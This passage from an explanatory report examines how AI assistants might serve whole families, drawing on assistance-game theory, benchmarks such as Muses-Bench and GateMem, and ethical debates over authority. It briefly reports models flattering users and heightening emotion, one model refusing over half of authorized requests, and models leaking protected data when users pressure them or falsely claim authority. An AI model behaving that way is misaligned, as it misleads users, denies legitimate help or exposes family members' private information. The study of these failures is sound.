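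If memory makes a model more flattering, and flattery makes people surer that they are right, then an assistant with memory should make the daughter less willing to compromise. This is a reasonable prediction from the combined findings, but the DeepMind trial, which came closest to testing it, did not measure willingness to compromise. Its designers had also told all the models not to heighten the emotion in a conversation, which some had done in a pilot. A commercial assistant with different instructions might have stronger effects, or weaker ones if it resembles GPT 5.1.

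Even the effect of three weeks of flattery may not count as entrenchment. The researchers asked their last questions as the conversations ended, so the dissatisfaction could have faded within days. Similarly, a typed paragraph about social approval may have affected the shoe choices in Savani's experiments only briefly. Entrenchment also requires people to think and act more on what they want, considered apart from other people. Someone who finds her relatives tiresome after talking to a flattering assistant may still turn down a job because her mother would be lonely.

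Almost nothing is known about how flattery from assistants affects people whose families make decisions together. The experiments recruited only Americans, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that the effects could differ in size or direction elsewhere. An assistant that affirms a user's wishes might have more influence on someone who rarely hears that her wishes matter, or it might have less because she wants her father's approval instead.

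## Tests of language models that serve several people at once

In the flattery experiments, one person described a dispute and the other had no chance to answer. If the daughter's father joins the conversation, the assistant must serve two people. It has to keep track of who said what and who may know it, and decide what to do when they want different things. AI theorists have worked on this problem since at least 2017, and a few recent benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) measure how well language models handle it.

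### Reasons to misstate a want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goals it must learn by watching what the person does. Because the machine's only objective is to serve that person, the person benefits from teaching it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied what changes when the machine serves several people. If the machine tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, each person may gain by misleading it, because each cares about their own payoff.

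Suppose a heating system watches a father and daughter set the thermostat and then keeps the house at the average. He likes 22 degrees and she likes 19, so honest settings would give 20.5. If she knows what he will choose, she can work out the setting that brings the average down to 19:

2 × 19 − 22 = 16

When a system averages people's answers, one person can exaggerate his to change the result, for example by answering 28 to bring the average back up to 22. People can exaggerate their film ratings to a group recommender in the same way. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a standard method of inferring goals from behaviour has the same weakness. In their simulation, two people each demonstrated a route across a small grid. The second person did best by taking the route she preferred when their goals overlapped, but when their goals had nothing in common, she did better with a route she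 would never have taken alone.

A better rule would not solve the problem. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any rule that chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance will sometimes reward people for acting strategically, unless one person dictates the result.

The proposed remedy is to make people live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write a person's total payoff as

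β · R(what she does herself) + R(what the machine does afterwards)

R is her payoff, and β is how much the first stage matters to her compared with the second. If the daughter has to spend a month at 16 degrees before the system takes over, β is large and she loses a lot by lying. In the simplest version, where payoffs are whole numbers up to some maximum M, nobody gains by lying once β is greater than M. Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to lie. When three people vote on three options and voting carries no penalty, a voter has reason to vote strategically in a third of the possible sets of preferences. The share falls to a ninth if the voter's own trial matters as much as the machine's later choice.

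This could work for heating or meals, which a family can easily try out, but the daughter can't both take the job and turn it down to show an assistant which she prefers. The remedy also assumes that people's choices for themselves show what they want, yet more than a third of the Mumbai students in Savani's experiment didn't choose the pen they liked best. In these models, people misstate their wants only for their own gain, whereas the daughter might pretend for her mother's sake that she doesn't mind staying.

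### Principals who expect different things

Both the collective household model and many designs for shared machines give each person a weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, because any efficient plan then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) showed in *Servant of Many Masters* that this result fails when people hold different beliefs.

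In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. An even split gives them 20 each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan before they see the cake, even though neither cares about its colour.

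No fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's interests produces the plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its color. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Critch and Russell proved that an efficient robot must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot later observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all of it.

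Critch and Russell mention household robots controlled by a family as one possible use. A daughter might expect a company to grow while her father expects it to fail within a year. They could agree that she will go, and that his view will count for more in the next decision if he is right. Each might accept this because each expects to be right.

The agreement could break down once one party has lost, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties would have to remain willing to honour it. Another objection is that a grandmother who is bad at predicting events would gradually lose her say in the family, even over her own care. The theorem shows what is efficient given the starting weights and beliefs, but a family could reasonably give up some efficiency to prevent that.

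### A format with one user

Language models also start from a format designed for one person. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that chat software normally labels each message with one of a few roles, such as the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user and the assistant. If a daughter and her father both write, the software puts their messages under the same user role, with a name in front of each. The names are ordinary text, so unless the software guards against it, the father could impersonate his daughter by typing her name before a message.

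Training has the same limitation. A reward model scores each answer with a single number, r, and predicts raters' choices from the difference between two scores:

probability that A is preferred to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If an answer delights the daughter and upsets her father, r can only be a blend of their reactions, and the developer never has to say how much each person counts.

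Nobody knows yet how much separate roles would help, because the models that Yang and colleagues tested did not offer them. The researchers compared three ways of marking who was speaking, and the models controlled private information about equally well with each.

### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant's task as choosing an action a to

maximize Σ w_i · U_i(a), with a in the allowed set F

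U_i measures how well the action serves person i, and w_i is a weight set in advance. The set F excludes actions that would grant a request over a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and actions that would reveal private information to anyone the policy doesn't authorize.

Their test, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios, all set in workplaces with invented staff:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A chief executive might order a halt to new development while an engineer asks to continue and to blog about it. The model gets one score for accepting the right requests and another for carrying them out, for example by keeping a report under 100 words.
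- **Private information.** The model guards something like a salary database. It should answer the head of personnel and refuse the engineer, who may claim false authorization, apply pressure or play a role.
- **Meetings.** The model must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend. Some participants reveal when they are free only if asked.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of them.

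| Model | Accepting the right requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness to authorized people | Meetings scheduled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
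| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average score and was the best at scheduling meetings, but it failed in a fifth of the scheduling cases. Nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted than when they were compatible. GLM-5.3's score fell from 94.2 to 91.2, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. Newer models have come out since and may do better.

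Models also tended to protect privacy less as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A father who got no answer when he first asked what his daughter had said might therefore get one by asking again.

A model can protect privacy by refusing almost everyone, so the benchmark also scores usefulness. In a closer analysis of final replies, GPT-5.2 never leaked protected information but failed 55 percent of authorized requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only 4 percent of those requests but leaked protected information in 36 percent of conversations. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Whether a leak or a refusal is worse for a family depends on the information. The daughter would suffer more from a leak about her job offer, while her mother might suffer more if the assistant refused to tell her when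 her own hospital appointment was.

To test whether the presence of several people caused these leaks, Yang and colleagues reran the conversations with only the attacker present. Three of the four models they retested leaked more often. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32 percent of conversations, perhaps because the legitimate users' requests had served as reminders of the policy. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaked less often, and its privacy score fell three times as far when other people were present as when the attacker was alone. All four models were more useful to authorized users when no one else was present.

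Extra people had a much clearer effect on scheduling. In another rerun, a single organizer used everyone's calendars to answer for them. Success rose by 15 to 32 points, even though the participants and their constraints were the same. Current models may therefore handle family logistics better when one parent is in charge than when everyone gives instructions.

The scenarios are invented, and another language model played the people in the privacy and meeting scenarios. Scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points when a weaker model played them, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the exact scores. Human raters found a sample of 60 cases from these two scenarios plausible, rating them 4.18 out of 5 on average.

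### A company's ranks and a family's authority

The rules in Muses-Bench are fixed in advance. Each employee has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive, and a separate list determines who may see private information. Yang and colleagues tested whether models comply with a given policy and left the general problem of combining people's preferences to later work. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply rules that a family has already set.

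Many families have no agreed ranking of authority among their members, and a single ranking might not suit them. *Who Guides Whom?* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi Muslim families, recommends that technology limit each person's authority to the relevant domain, explain why boundaries exist and let people revise them. It also recommends that AI not present itself as the final judge of family concerns. Anthropic's constitution already lets a developer divide authority by subject.

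Models may follow a simple hierarchy more reliably than authority that depends on who owns the task. In one variation of the workplace test, the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on task ownership. Three models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. A model that does this might side with a father about a decision the family had left to his daughter. More explicit rules didn't reliably help. Adding a register of everyone's identity and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, raised one model's accuracy by 7.3 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8.

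Someone also has to set the rules, and that can end up being whoever has technical control. *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families use energy at home, describes a husband who sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't turn on the lights through the voice assistant. She thought the assistant was broken. A system that enforced his settings perfectly would be following a policy she had never agreed to.

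*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on family education, argues that even a better settings page could only record a first preference, not settle a conflict between a child's privacy and a caregiver's responsibility. It proposes that evaluators track whose objections change a rule and whether children gain more say as they gain experience, neither of which a score for following a fixed policy would measure.

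### Who lives in the simulated homes

Some benchmarks for home assistants include only one resident. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home with one person and an assistant that decides when to offer suggestions, and repeats this with 32 invented personalities. The resident rates each suggestion on its fit with their preferences, its timing, how often suggestions come, and how clearly and safely the assistant communicates. The assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4 as it learned from these ratings. The ratings don't cover effects on other people, so an assistant could get full marks for suggesting loud music at an hour when a baby would be asleep in a real household.

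*PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes families. Its 1,100 generated households have over 2,000 members, each with their own habits and preferences. In one task, the assistant makes a plan using the home's appliances. A language model then plays each member in turn to score the plan, and also scores it for the household as a whole. Separate scores could reveal a plan that pleases two people but goes against a third's preferences. However, the main comparison between assistants ranks their plans by the household's preferences, which again raises the question of whose preferences count as the household's.

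*PEC-Home* (2026) contains 1,780 dialogues about commands that become shorter and vaguer as people get used to an assistant. Family members may mean different things by a "comfortable temperature", so the assistant has to know who is speaking. Identifying the speaker helps the assistant interpret the request, but it doesn't determine what temperature to set when someone with a different preference is in the same room.

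Household robots face conflicts of this kind even when no one has given them instructions. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) made 8,707 images of homes in which a robot must choose between actions that favour different values, such as clearing up a spill or comforting someone who is crying. The ten models tested tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritize a value they usually ranked lower, the models chose the wrong action about 80 percent of the time, so a robot might not put privacy first even if a family asked it to. Most of the conflicts are probably not between family members, since 61 percent of the images show only one person.

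In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) trained a small model to serve a whole family by mediating between children, older people and neurodivergent adults. The evidence for it is poor, because they report two different results for what appears to be the same comparison with a system of several agents. The fairness scores are 90 against 85 percent in their summary, but 82 against 61 percent in their introduction. Neither result is much use until they explain the difference.

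### Memory with access rules

An assistant that serves a family over months also needs to remember things without telling everyone. *GateMem* (2026) tests this in hospitals, offices, schools and homes. The household part has 23 long stories, each with about ten people, including partners, children, carers and cleaners. They share schedules, door codes and payment details with one assistant and ask it 552 questions across the stories. A third of the questions come from people entitled to the answer, a third seek protected information, and a third try to recover something a person had asked the assistant to delete.

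The overall score multiplies the three results:

score = U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

U is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, A is the rate of access failures and F is the rate of deletion failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best household score, 68.5 out of 100, with the whole history in its prompt. It answered 85.3 percent of legitimate questions properly and failed 17.9 percent of access checks and 2.2 percent of deletion checks. With Mem0, a memory system that Bensal and colleagues had also tested, the same model answered only 19.6 percent of legitimate questions properly and scored 14.0. Condensed memories take less processing, but in this case they lost most of the information the family needed.

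In these tests, the model usually receives the protected information and has to decide whether to reveal it. *AIM* (2026) takes a safer approach, blocking other people's private memories when the system searches its store, before they reach the model. It also describes Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design with one store for private memories and another for shared ones. Google's CC avoids part of the problem by using only what members have chosen to share.

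Blocking works only if the system labels each memory correctly. If a daughter types a note about her mother's illness, the system may treat it as the daughter's private memory, although her mother has at least as strong a claim to it. *GateMem* supplies both the access rules and the asker's identity, and a shared phone may provide neither. It also accepts an open refusal as a correct answer, but such a refusal would reveal that private information exists, which Nirapod's second gallery was built to hide. An assistant could avoid this by giving the same reply to every question about another person's private matters, whether or not it has anything stored.

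### Mediators

A mediator, like the group-chat assistant that Jannach and colleagues imagined, would help people reach their own decision instead of weighing their wishes for them. In *Supporting Couples' Social Well-being in Daily Life* (2026), one couple designed such an assistant. They got on well face to face but misunderstood each other's text messages. They worried that a language model would misread their feelings or make their messages seem inauthentic, so they wanted a mediator that would notice the start of an argument and prompt them to consider each other's view, without telling them what to do. This design exercise doesn't show that the assistant would work.

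Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, assigned people in non-family disputes to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did. It also seemed better at helping people find outcomes that benefited both sides, but that result was only marginally significant. Because the human mediators were novices, the study doesn't show that AI would outperform a trained family mediator.

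Calm is also an incomplete measure of success in a family. If the daughter gave up the job quietly to end an argument, a mediator scored on negative emotion might appear to have done well. *PEMAND* (2026) uses language models to simulate family members negotiating, to predict what households will decide. Researchers could use similar simulations to find obvious faults in a mediator cheaply. But a simulated daughter has only the wishes her designers gave her, so a proper test would need real families, and researchers would have to ask each member privately, some weeks later, whether they still accepted the decision.

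## Arguments over whom an assistant should serve

Researchers can score how well a model follows a family's rules, but someone must first decide whether a family should be giving it rules. An assistant could take its instructions from the person who signed in, from the household, or from a wider community such as an Indigenous nation. It could also let each person choose, for each decision, whether to decide alone, consult others or defer to them. Defenders of all four views can agree that the father's feelings about the job matter, but they disagree about whether he has any authority over the help his daughter gets.

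### The individual and her family

The view that an assistant should serve the individual doesn't have to be selfish. The daughter alone gives the instructions, but her parents count in two ways. Her own values include concern for them and a wish that the three of them decide together, so an assistant that ignored them would serve her badly. Her parents are also third parties whom the assistant must treat fairly, so it shouldn't help her lie to her father about the salary or write a message meant to frighten her mother into agreeing.

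Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) explain the duty to third parties in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by describing alignment as a relation between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, so it can fail by favouring its user too much over others or by sacrificing its user to everyone else. This protects the father, but only as a member of society, like any stranger, and this family would mostly argue about how much more a daughter owes her father than she owes a stranger.

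One argument for serving the individual is that she has the most at stake. In medicine, Hilde and James Lindemann-Nelson hold that patients should consider their relatives' concerns, but that those concerns can't override a patient's wishes because the patient has more to lose. Gilbar and Miola (2015), in *One Size Fits All?*, also describe John Hardwig's stricter position. Hardwig thinks that patients must give their relatives' interests the same weight as their own, and that the relatives' interests may even prevail when a decision affects the relatives dramatically. But he still starts from the patient's freedom to decide. The daughter could similarly have sole authority over the decision and a duty to weigh her parents' interests equally with her own, and an assistant could remind her of that duty without enforcing it.

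Martha Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that what matters is how each person fares, because a household can do well overall while one of its members does badly. The spending studies support this concern, because they show that a family's choices can depend on who holds the money.

The main difficulty is that the daughter's "own values" may not be stable. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalized adviser that builds one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, then gives advice meant to bring the two closer. Suppose the daughter told such an adviser in March that she wanted to make big decisions with her parents, but when she gets the job offer in June, she says she would rather decide alone. The adviser may have misunderstood her in March, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the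 same value but disown it now that it is harder to live by, which would be a form of akrasia, or weakness of will.

Lang calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser that keeps to what she said in March can't recognise real growth, but one that follows whatever she says now will indulge passing moods. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. It would ask what had changed since March, and a large, sudden change would need a better explanation than a small one. The adviser would normally support the value she had endorsed after reflection, but she could overturn that default.

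The reflective value isn't always the better one, though. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. The daughter's guilt about wanting to leave might similarly come only from her upbringing, so it doesn't prove that she really values staying. An adviser that demands a better explanation for new values than for old ones also favours whichever values she learned first.

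Lang also considers the objection that personalized advisers encourage solipsism by shutting users in with their own values. Lang replies that if someone wants to be a more loving spouse or father, a good adviser would hardly tell him to spend less time with his family or listen to them less. This is a fair reply for users with such aims, but the adviser still gets its information about the family mainly from one person. It can tell the daughter that it doesn't know her father's reasons and suggest that she ask him, but if she doesn't, he has no way to correct its record of him.

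*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, offers a way to strengthen his position without making him a principal. They argue that developers should align an assistant with standards suited to its social role, instead of with its user's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Most people already think of solicitors this way, as following a client's instructions within professional rules that the client didn't write. A rule for assistants might be to ask who else would be worse off before helping with a major move. Parents could help set that rule without having a vote on this particular job.

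However, the negotiators might not agree on what the role is. Some fathers would say that anyone who advises an unmarried daughter should answer to her parents. A standard that these fathers and their daughters could all accept might be too vague to settle their disagreements.

### The household as one decision-maker

The best-developed case for the household comes from medical ethics. Fan (1997), in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, argues that Western and East Asian principles of autonomy share no common core. The Western principle requires self-determination, lets each person define what is good for them, and promotes independence. The East Asian principle requires family-determination, holds that some things are good for a person regardless of what they want, and promotes harmonious dependence. If Fan is right, an assistant that respects a daughter's autonomy by asking what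 she wants is already applying the Western principle.

Fan (2015), in *Informed Consent*, defends family decisions about treatment in more detail, drawing on other bioethicists' work. Serious illness can leave a patient frightened and confused, while relatives who share her history can judge whether a choice fits the life she has led. They also provide most of her care. People work out what they value by talking with those close to them, so a choice the patient makes without her family isn't necessarily more her own. Fan therefore wants patient and family to share authority, with neither having the sole right to decide.

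Some of this doesn't apply to a healthy 24-year-old with a job offer, who isn't confused and doesn't need nursing. But the argument about shared lives does, and Rui Deng, a bioethicist Fan cites, lists employment and marriage among the decisions relatives have a moral duty to join. Fan also objects to the usual default, under which doctors treat patients as individuals unless the patients explicitly ask for something else. An assistant with a single account holder has the same default, and a daughter who has never thought of herself as deciding alone may not realise she could ask for a different one.

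Shared authority needs a rule for disagreement. For medical research, Deng proposes that a person may join a significant trial only if both she and her family agree, and that the family can never make her join. Applied to the job, this rule would prevent her parents from sending her away against her will, but she couldn't leave without their consent, so any disagreement would end with her staying. That is sensible for a risky experiment, where doing nothing is usually safer. With a career, turning down the offer may be the greater risk, so a family that adopted Deng's rule would partly decide the matter in advance by requiring consent for the move but not for staying.

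Some of the strongest evidence against letting families decide for patients comes from a culture that supposedly favours it. For *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, Li, Walker and Nie (2025) interviewed 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing about a practice in which the family hears the diagnosis first, decides what the patient may know and makes the final decision. Most patients and relatives thought the practice generally appropriate, but most people in all three groups said they would not choose it if they were the patient. They explained that they were strong enough for bad news, though other people might not be.

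One woman with leukaemia had heard from her husband only that she had "some problems" and would recover with infusions. She repeatedly refused a bone marrow transplant because she thought she didn't need one. She learned the truth at the end of her fifth course of treatment, more than a year after her diagnosis, and then accepted the transplant. Other patients said they felt hurt when relatives and doctors avoided their questions.

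The study can't show how often such harm occurs. Only three of the patients had initially been kept from the truth, and the researchers didn't interview patients who still didn't know their diagnosis, some of whom may have been happier not knowing. Several participants also described people who declined quickly after hearing bad news. But the change in people's answers is a serious problem for the household view. If relatives want families to decide for others but not for themselves, a family's agreement that it should decide may mostly reflect the views of the members with less at stake.

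Fan could reply that these families fell short of the ideal, since the patient should share in the family's authority. Fan also holds that Confucian ethics relies on virtues such as filial piety and mutual concern, but that individual rights come into force when those virtues fail. A doctor who finds that relatives are acting against a patient's interests must step in and tell the patient the truth. Unless the case is urgent, the family and doctor must persuade a competent patient to accept treatment, not coerce her.

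A household assistant would have trouble applying this fallback. A doctor can examine the patient, judge her medical interests and draw on professional authority, but no comparable expert can say which job is best for the daughter. An assistant that hears only the family's joint conversation also may not detect that she has given in. Fan notes that other people look down on families that can't reach agreement, which gives a dissenting member another reason to keep quiet. So even an assistant that serves the household needs to give each member a private way to tell it that something is wrong.

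### A community with its own institutions

Supporters of a still wider principal often start from Ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African ethical outlook in which someone becomes a person through relationships with others. In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi (2020) argues that AI development has depended on a Western view of personhood as rationality, and proposes a relational view instead. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), Mhlambi argues that the harms of automated decision systems are in essence violations of people's relational personhood.

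This has practical consequences for consent. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes the usual model, in which privacy is a personal right to control one's data and consent is a single transaction. Ubuntu and other relational frameworks challenge the idea that individuals can exercise such rights alone, because data about one person also affects others. If the daughter tells her assistant about an inherited illness, for example, she also discloses something about her parents. *Beyond the Algorithm* applies similar thinking to African clinics, where an AI system could recommend the right treatment for a patient's condition but ignore her family obligations and her ability to follow the advice.

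These are good reasons for an assistant to consider more than the user, but they don't make a community its principal. Someone can believe that the daughter became who she is through other people and still think that she alone should instruct her assistant. *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (Tiribelli, 2023), for example, draws on Ubuntu and relational autonomy to rethink the principle of autonomy, which is different from giving a community control.

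Indigenous data governance addresses authority more fully. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) sets out four principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana, and the drafters meant them to complement existing principles for making scientific data easier to find and reuse. The CARE principles cover a people's stories, clan knowledge and cultural sites, as well as health and census records about its individual members.

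The argument for a community principal is strongest for things that no single member has the right to give away. Suppose someone asks an assistant to record a ceremonial story and adapt it for a children's book. Her consent isn't enough if the story belongs to a clan, because the other members could lose control of it as soon as the assistant shared it. Carroll and colleagues describe a 2019 Smithsonian directive that recognises this kind of claim. It classifies digital material as sensitive if, for instance, a community regards it as the private domain of particular clans or societies, or thinks people need a certain level of knowledge to view it. An assistant could follow a nation's rules of this kind even when a user who belongs to that nation asks it not to.

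Carroll and colleagues name Indigenous Peoples and their nations as the holders of these rights. They distinguish them from communities in the looser sense of groups of individuals, and from businesses, non-profits and health organisations, which hold no inherent sovereignty. A developer therefore can't get a nation's permission by consulting a charity. This settles who speaks for the community where a nation has institutions that its members accept, although members may dispute those too. A religious minority or an immigrant neighbourhood often has no such institution, and an assistant that claimed to serve such a group would in practice serve whoever its developer had consulted.

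The best reply is to limit a community's authority to what its members hold in common. The CARE principles concern the control and use of data, which is very different from having a say in where a member works.

### Domination, adaptation and stereotypes

Making a group the principal also raises the question of who holds power inside it. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that group rights can strengthen the men who already dominate a group. She warned that older women often help enforce the rules, so young women especially need a voice when a group negotiates its rights. An assistant that asked the daughter's mother to speak for the women of the family could easily miss the daughter's own view.

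The philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to power that another person can use at will, even if they never use it. A kind father who could evict his daughter still dominates her in this sense. If her assistant needed his approval to act, she would depend on his goodwill for help with job applications as well as for her home.

A subtler worry is adaptive preferences, wants that people have reduced to fit what they can get. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently. If the daughter had stopped wanting a career because she never expected to have one, a private conversation might not reveal the want. This is also an objection to serving the individual, because a personalized assistant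 would learn her reduced wants and satisfy them.

The idea of adaptive preferences is dangerous when used carelessly, since anyone can use it to dismiss a choice they dislike. Serene Khader gives a stricter test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A person's preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with her basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up under better ones. Khader adds that such people can still reason well and may be accepting one loss to protect something else, so outsiders should find out by talking with them. Going hungry so that a brother can eat would probably meet this test, but wanting her father's agreement before she moves wouldn't, unless waiting for it would harm her much more than it seems to here.

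A private account doesn't free anyone by itself either. The daughter's father may have set up her phone or know her password, since the people who install devices often keep control of them. Even with privacy, she may have no savings and nowhere else to live. An assistant that urges her to be independent can't pay her rent, and if she follows its advice and loses her family's support, she may end up relying on an employer instead. *Decolonizing Universalism* (Khader, 2018) makes the related argument that feminists can oppose sexist oppression without treating independence from family as the goal. Still, privacy would let the daughter look up rents or a helpline before anyone could stop her.

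Having an assistant guess from a user's nationality whether she wants her family involved is stereotyping, and the guess would often be wrong. Most of the people Li and colleagues interviewed in China wanted to hear their own diagnosis, and elderly Americans of the same ethnic background disagreed about who should decide on life support. Gilbar and Miola note that members of a culture accept some of its beliefs and not others, and that some patients live by one set of values at home and another in public.

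Philosophers can also rely on stereotypes. Yilma (2025) questions the common assumptions that Ubuntu is a pan-African ethical system and that it is clear enough to guide AI. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that treating Ubuntu as the only African contribution leaves out thinkers who wrote about movement and encounters with others. Assuming that a daughter who consults her father must be under his control would be just as much of a stereotype.

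### Choosing how to decide

An assistant that can't guess what people want could let each person choose, for each decision, whether to decide alone, consult others or defer to them. Medicine has a precedent in the "informed waiver" that Gordon proposes in *Multiculturalism in Medical Decisionmaking* for patients who want a smaller role in decisions about their care. Gilbar and Miola think the most important choice for a patient to make independently is whether to decide for herself or hand the decision to a relative. Alasdair Maclean, whose work they discuss, adds that she needs only enough information to make that choice.

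This view depends on the idea that a person can defer to others and still govern herself. *The Autonomous-Relational Self* supports this idea by separating how far a person governs herself from how close she is to other people, two scales that people often confuse. A person can be high on both. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013), in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, likewise distinguish autonomy as independence from autonomy as acting in ways one endorses. If the daughter leaves the decision to her father because she trusts his judgment, she is less independent but may still be acting on her own reasons.

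Theorists of relational autonomy disagree about what autonomy requires. As Gilbar and Miola explain, Marina Oshana thinks that someone who hands over authority is no longer autonomous, even if she is content and reflected carefully first. John Christman requires only that she can reflect critically on her values and realistically imagine choosing otherwise. Catriona Mackenzie also requires that she see herself as having legitimate authority over her own life, and that other people recognise that authority. Gilbar and Miola prefer Mackenzie's account. They also cite work suggesting that a woman whose choices nobody respected when she was young may not trust herself enough to choose. Such a person might not be able to act on an offer to decide alone.

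Other critics think this view gives the individual too much authority. Fan quotes the bioethicist Ryan Nash, who says that asking a patient whether she would prefer family consent is already "the application of an individualistic system". Asking lets her choose whether to include her family, a right that family-determination denies her.

As a reply to Fan, letting each person choose begs the question because it assumes that authority starts with the individual, who may then lend it to her family. Its supporters therefore can't present it as neutral between cultures and have to defend it as a moderate form of individualism.

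They can do so fairly well, because its mistakes are easier to correct. If an assistant wrongly assumes that the daughter wants a choice, she can tell it to ask her father, but if it wrongly assumes that she accepts her family's authority, she may need their permission to change the setting. Fan's fallback also depends on somebody learning that the family has failed her, and an assistant will usually learn this only from her. But a question such as "Do you want to involve your parents?" suggests that leaving them out is normal, and hearing it before every decision might encourage her to see herself as separate from them. Asking "Who should be part of this decision?" implies less about whether they should be included.

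Family pressure is hard to deal with, because a person may choose to defer to her relatives for the same reason that she would have obeyed them. In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?*, Ho (2008) argues that family involvement can strengthen a patient's agency, and that clinicians should follow the patient's expressed wishes unless there is abuse or neglect. If they suspect pressure, Ho recommends that they talk to the patient alone about her goals, her family and how she makes decisions. Excluding relatives would harm some patients more than the relatives' influence would.

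*She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!* makes a similar distinction. A relative who tells a patient "You can't give up now" usually leaves her free to decide otherwise, but credible threats and abuse can take that freedom away. An assistant could ask the daughter in private what would happen if she said no. She can still defer freely if her father would be disappointed for a month, but if he would stop paying her sister's school fees, her deference is little evidence of what she wants. The assistant can't check her answer, and she may understand the danger of defying her father better than it does, so it shouldn't push her to defy him.

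Letting people choose how to make their own decisions also doesn't settle which decisions are theirs. The daughter can choose to decide alone about the job, and her father can do the same with the savings she would need for a deposit. If each thinks the move is theirs to decide, the assistant needs another rule.

### The job offer under each view

The table shows how an assistant might handle the job offer, depending on whom it serves.

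| Whom it serves | She asks whether to take the job | Her father asks what she has said | She wants to go and her parents object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual | Helps her weigh the job against her concern for her parents | Tells him nothing without her permission | Reminds her that she wanted their agreement, then writes the acceptance if she still asks |
| The household | Hears from all three before advising | Shares what she said to the family, but not what she reported in private | Keeps them talking and doesn't write the acceptance yet |
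| A community | Checks whether any recognised community rule applies | Follows the community's rules on information, if it has any | Has nothing to add unless a rule covers the job |
| Each person's choice of method | Asks how she wants to decide | Tells him what she has agreed to share | Follows the method she chose, and lets her change it |

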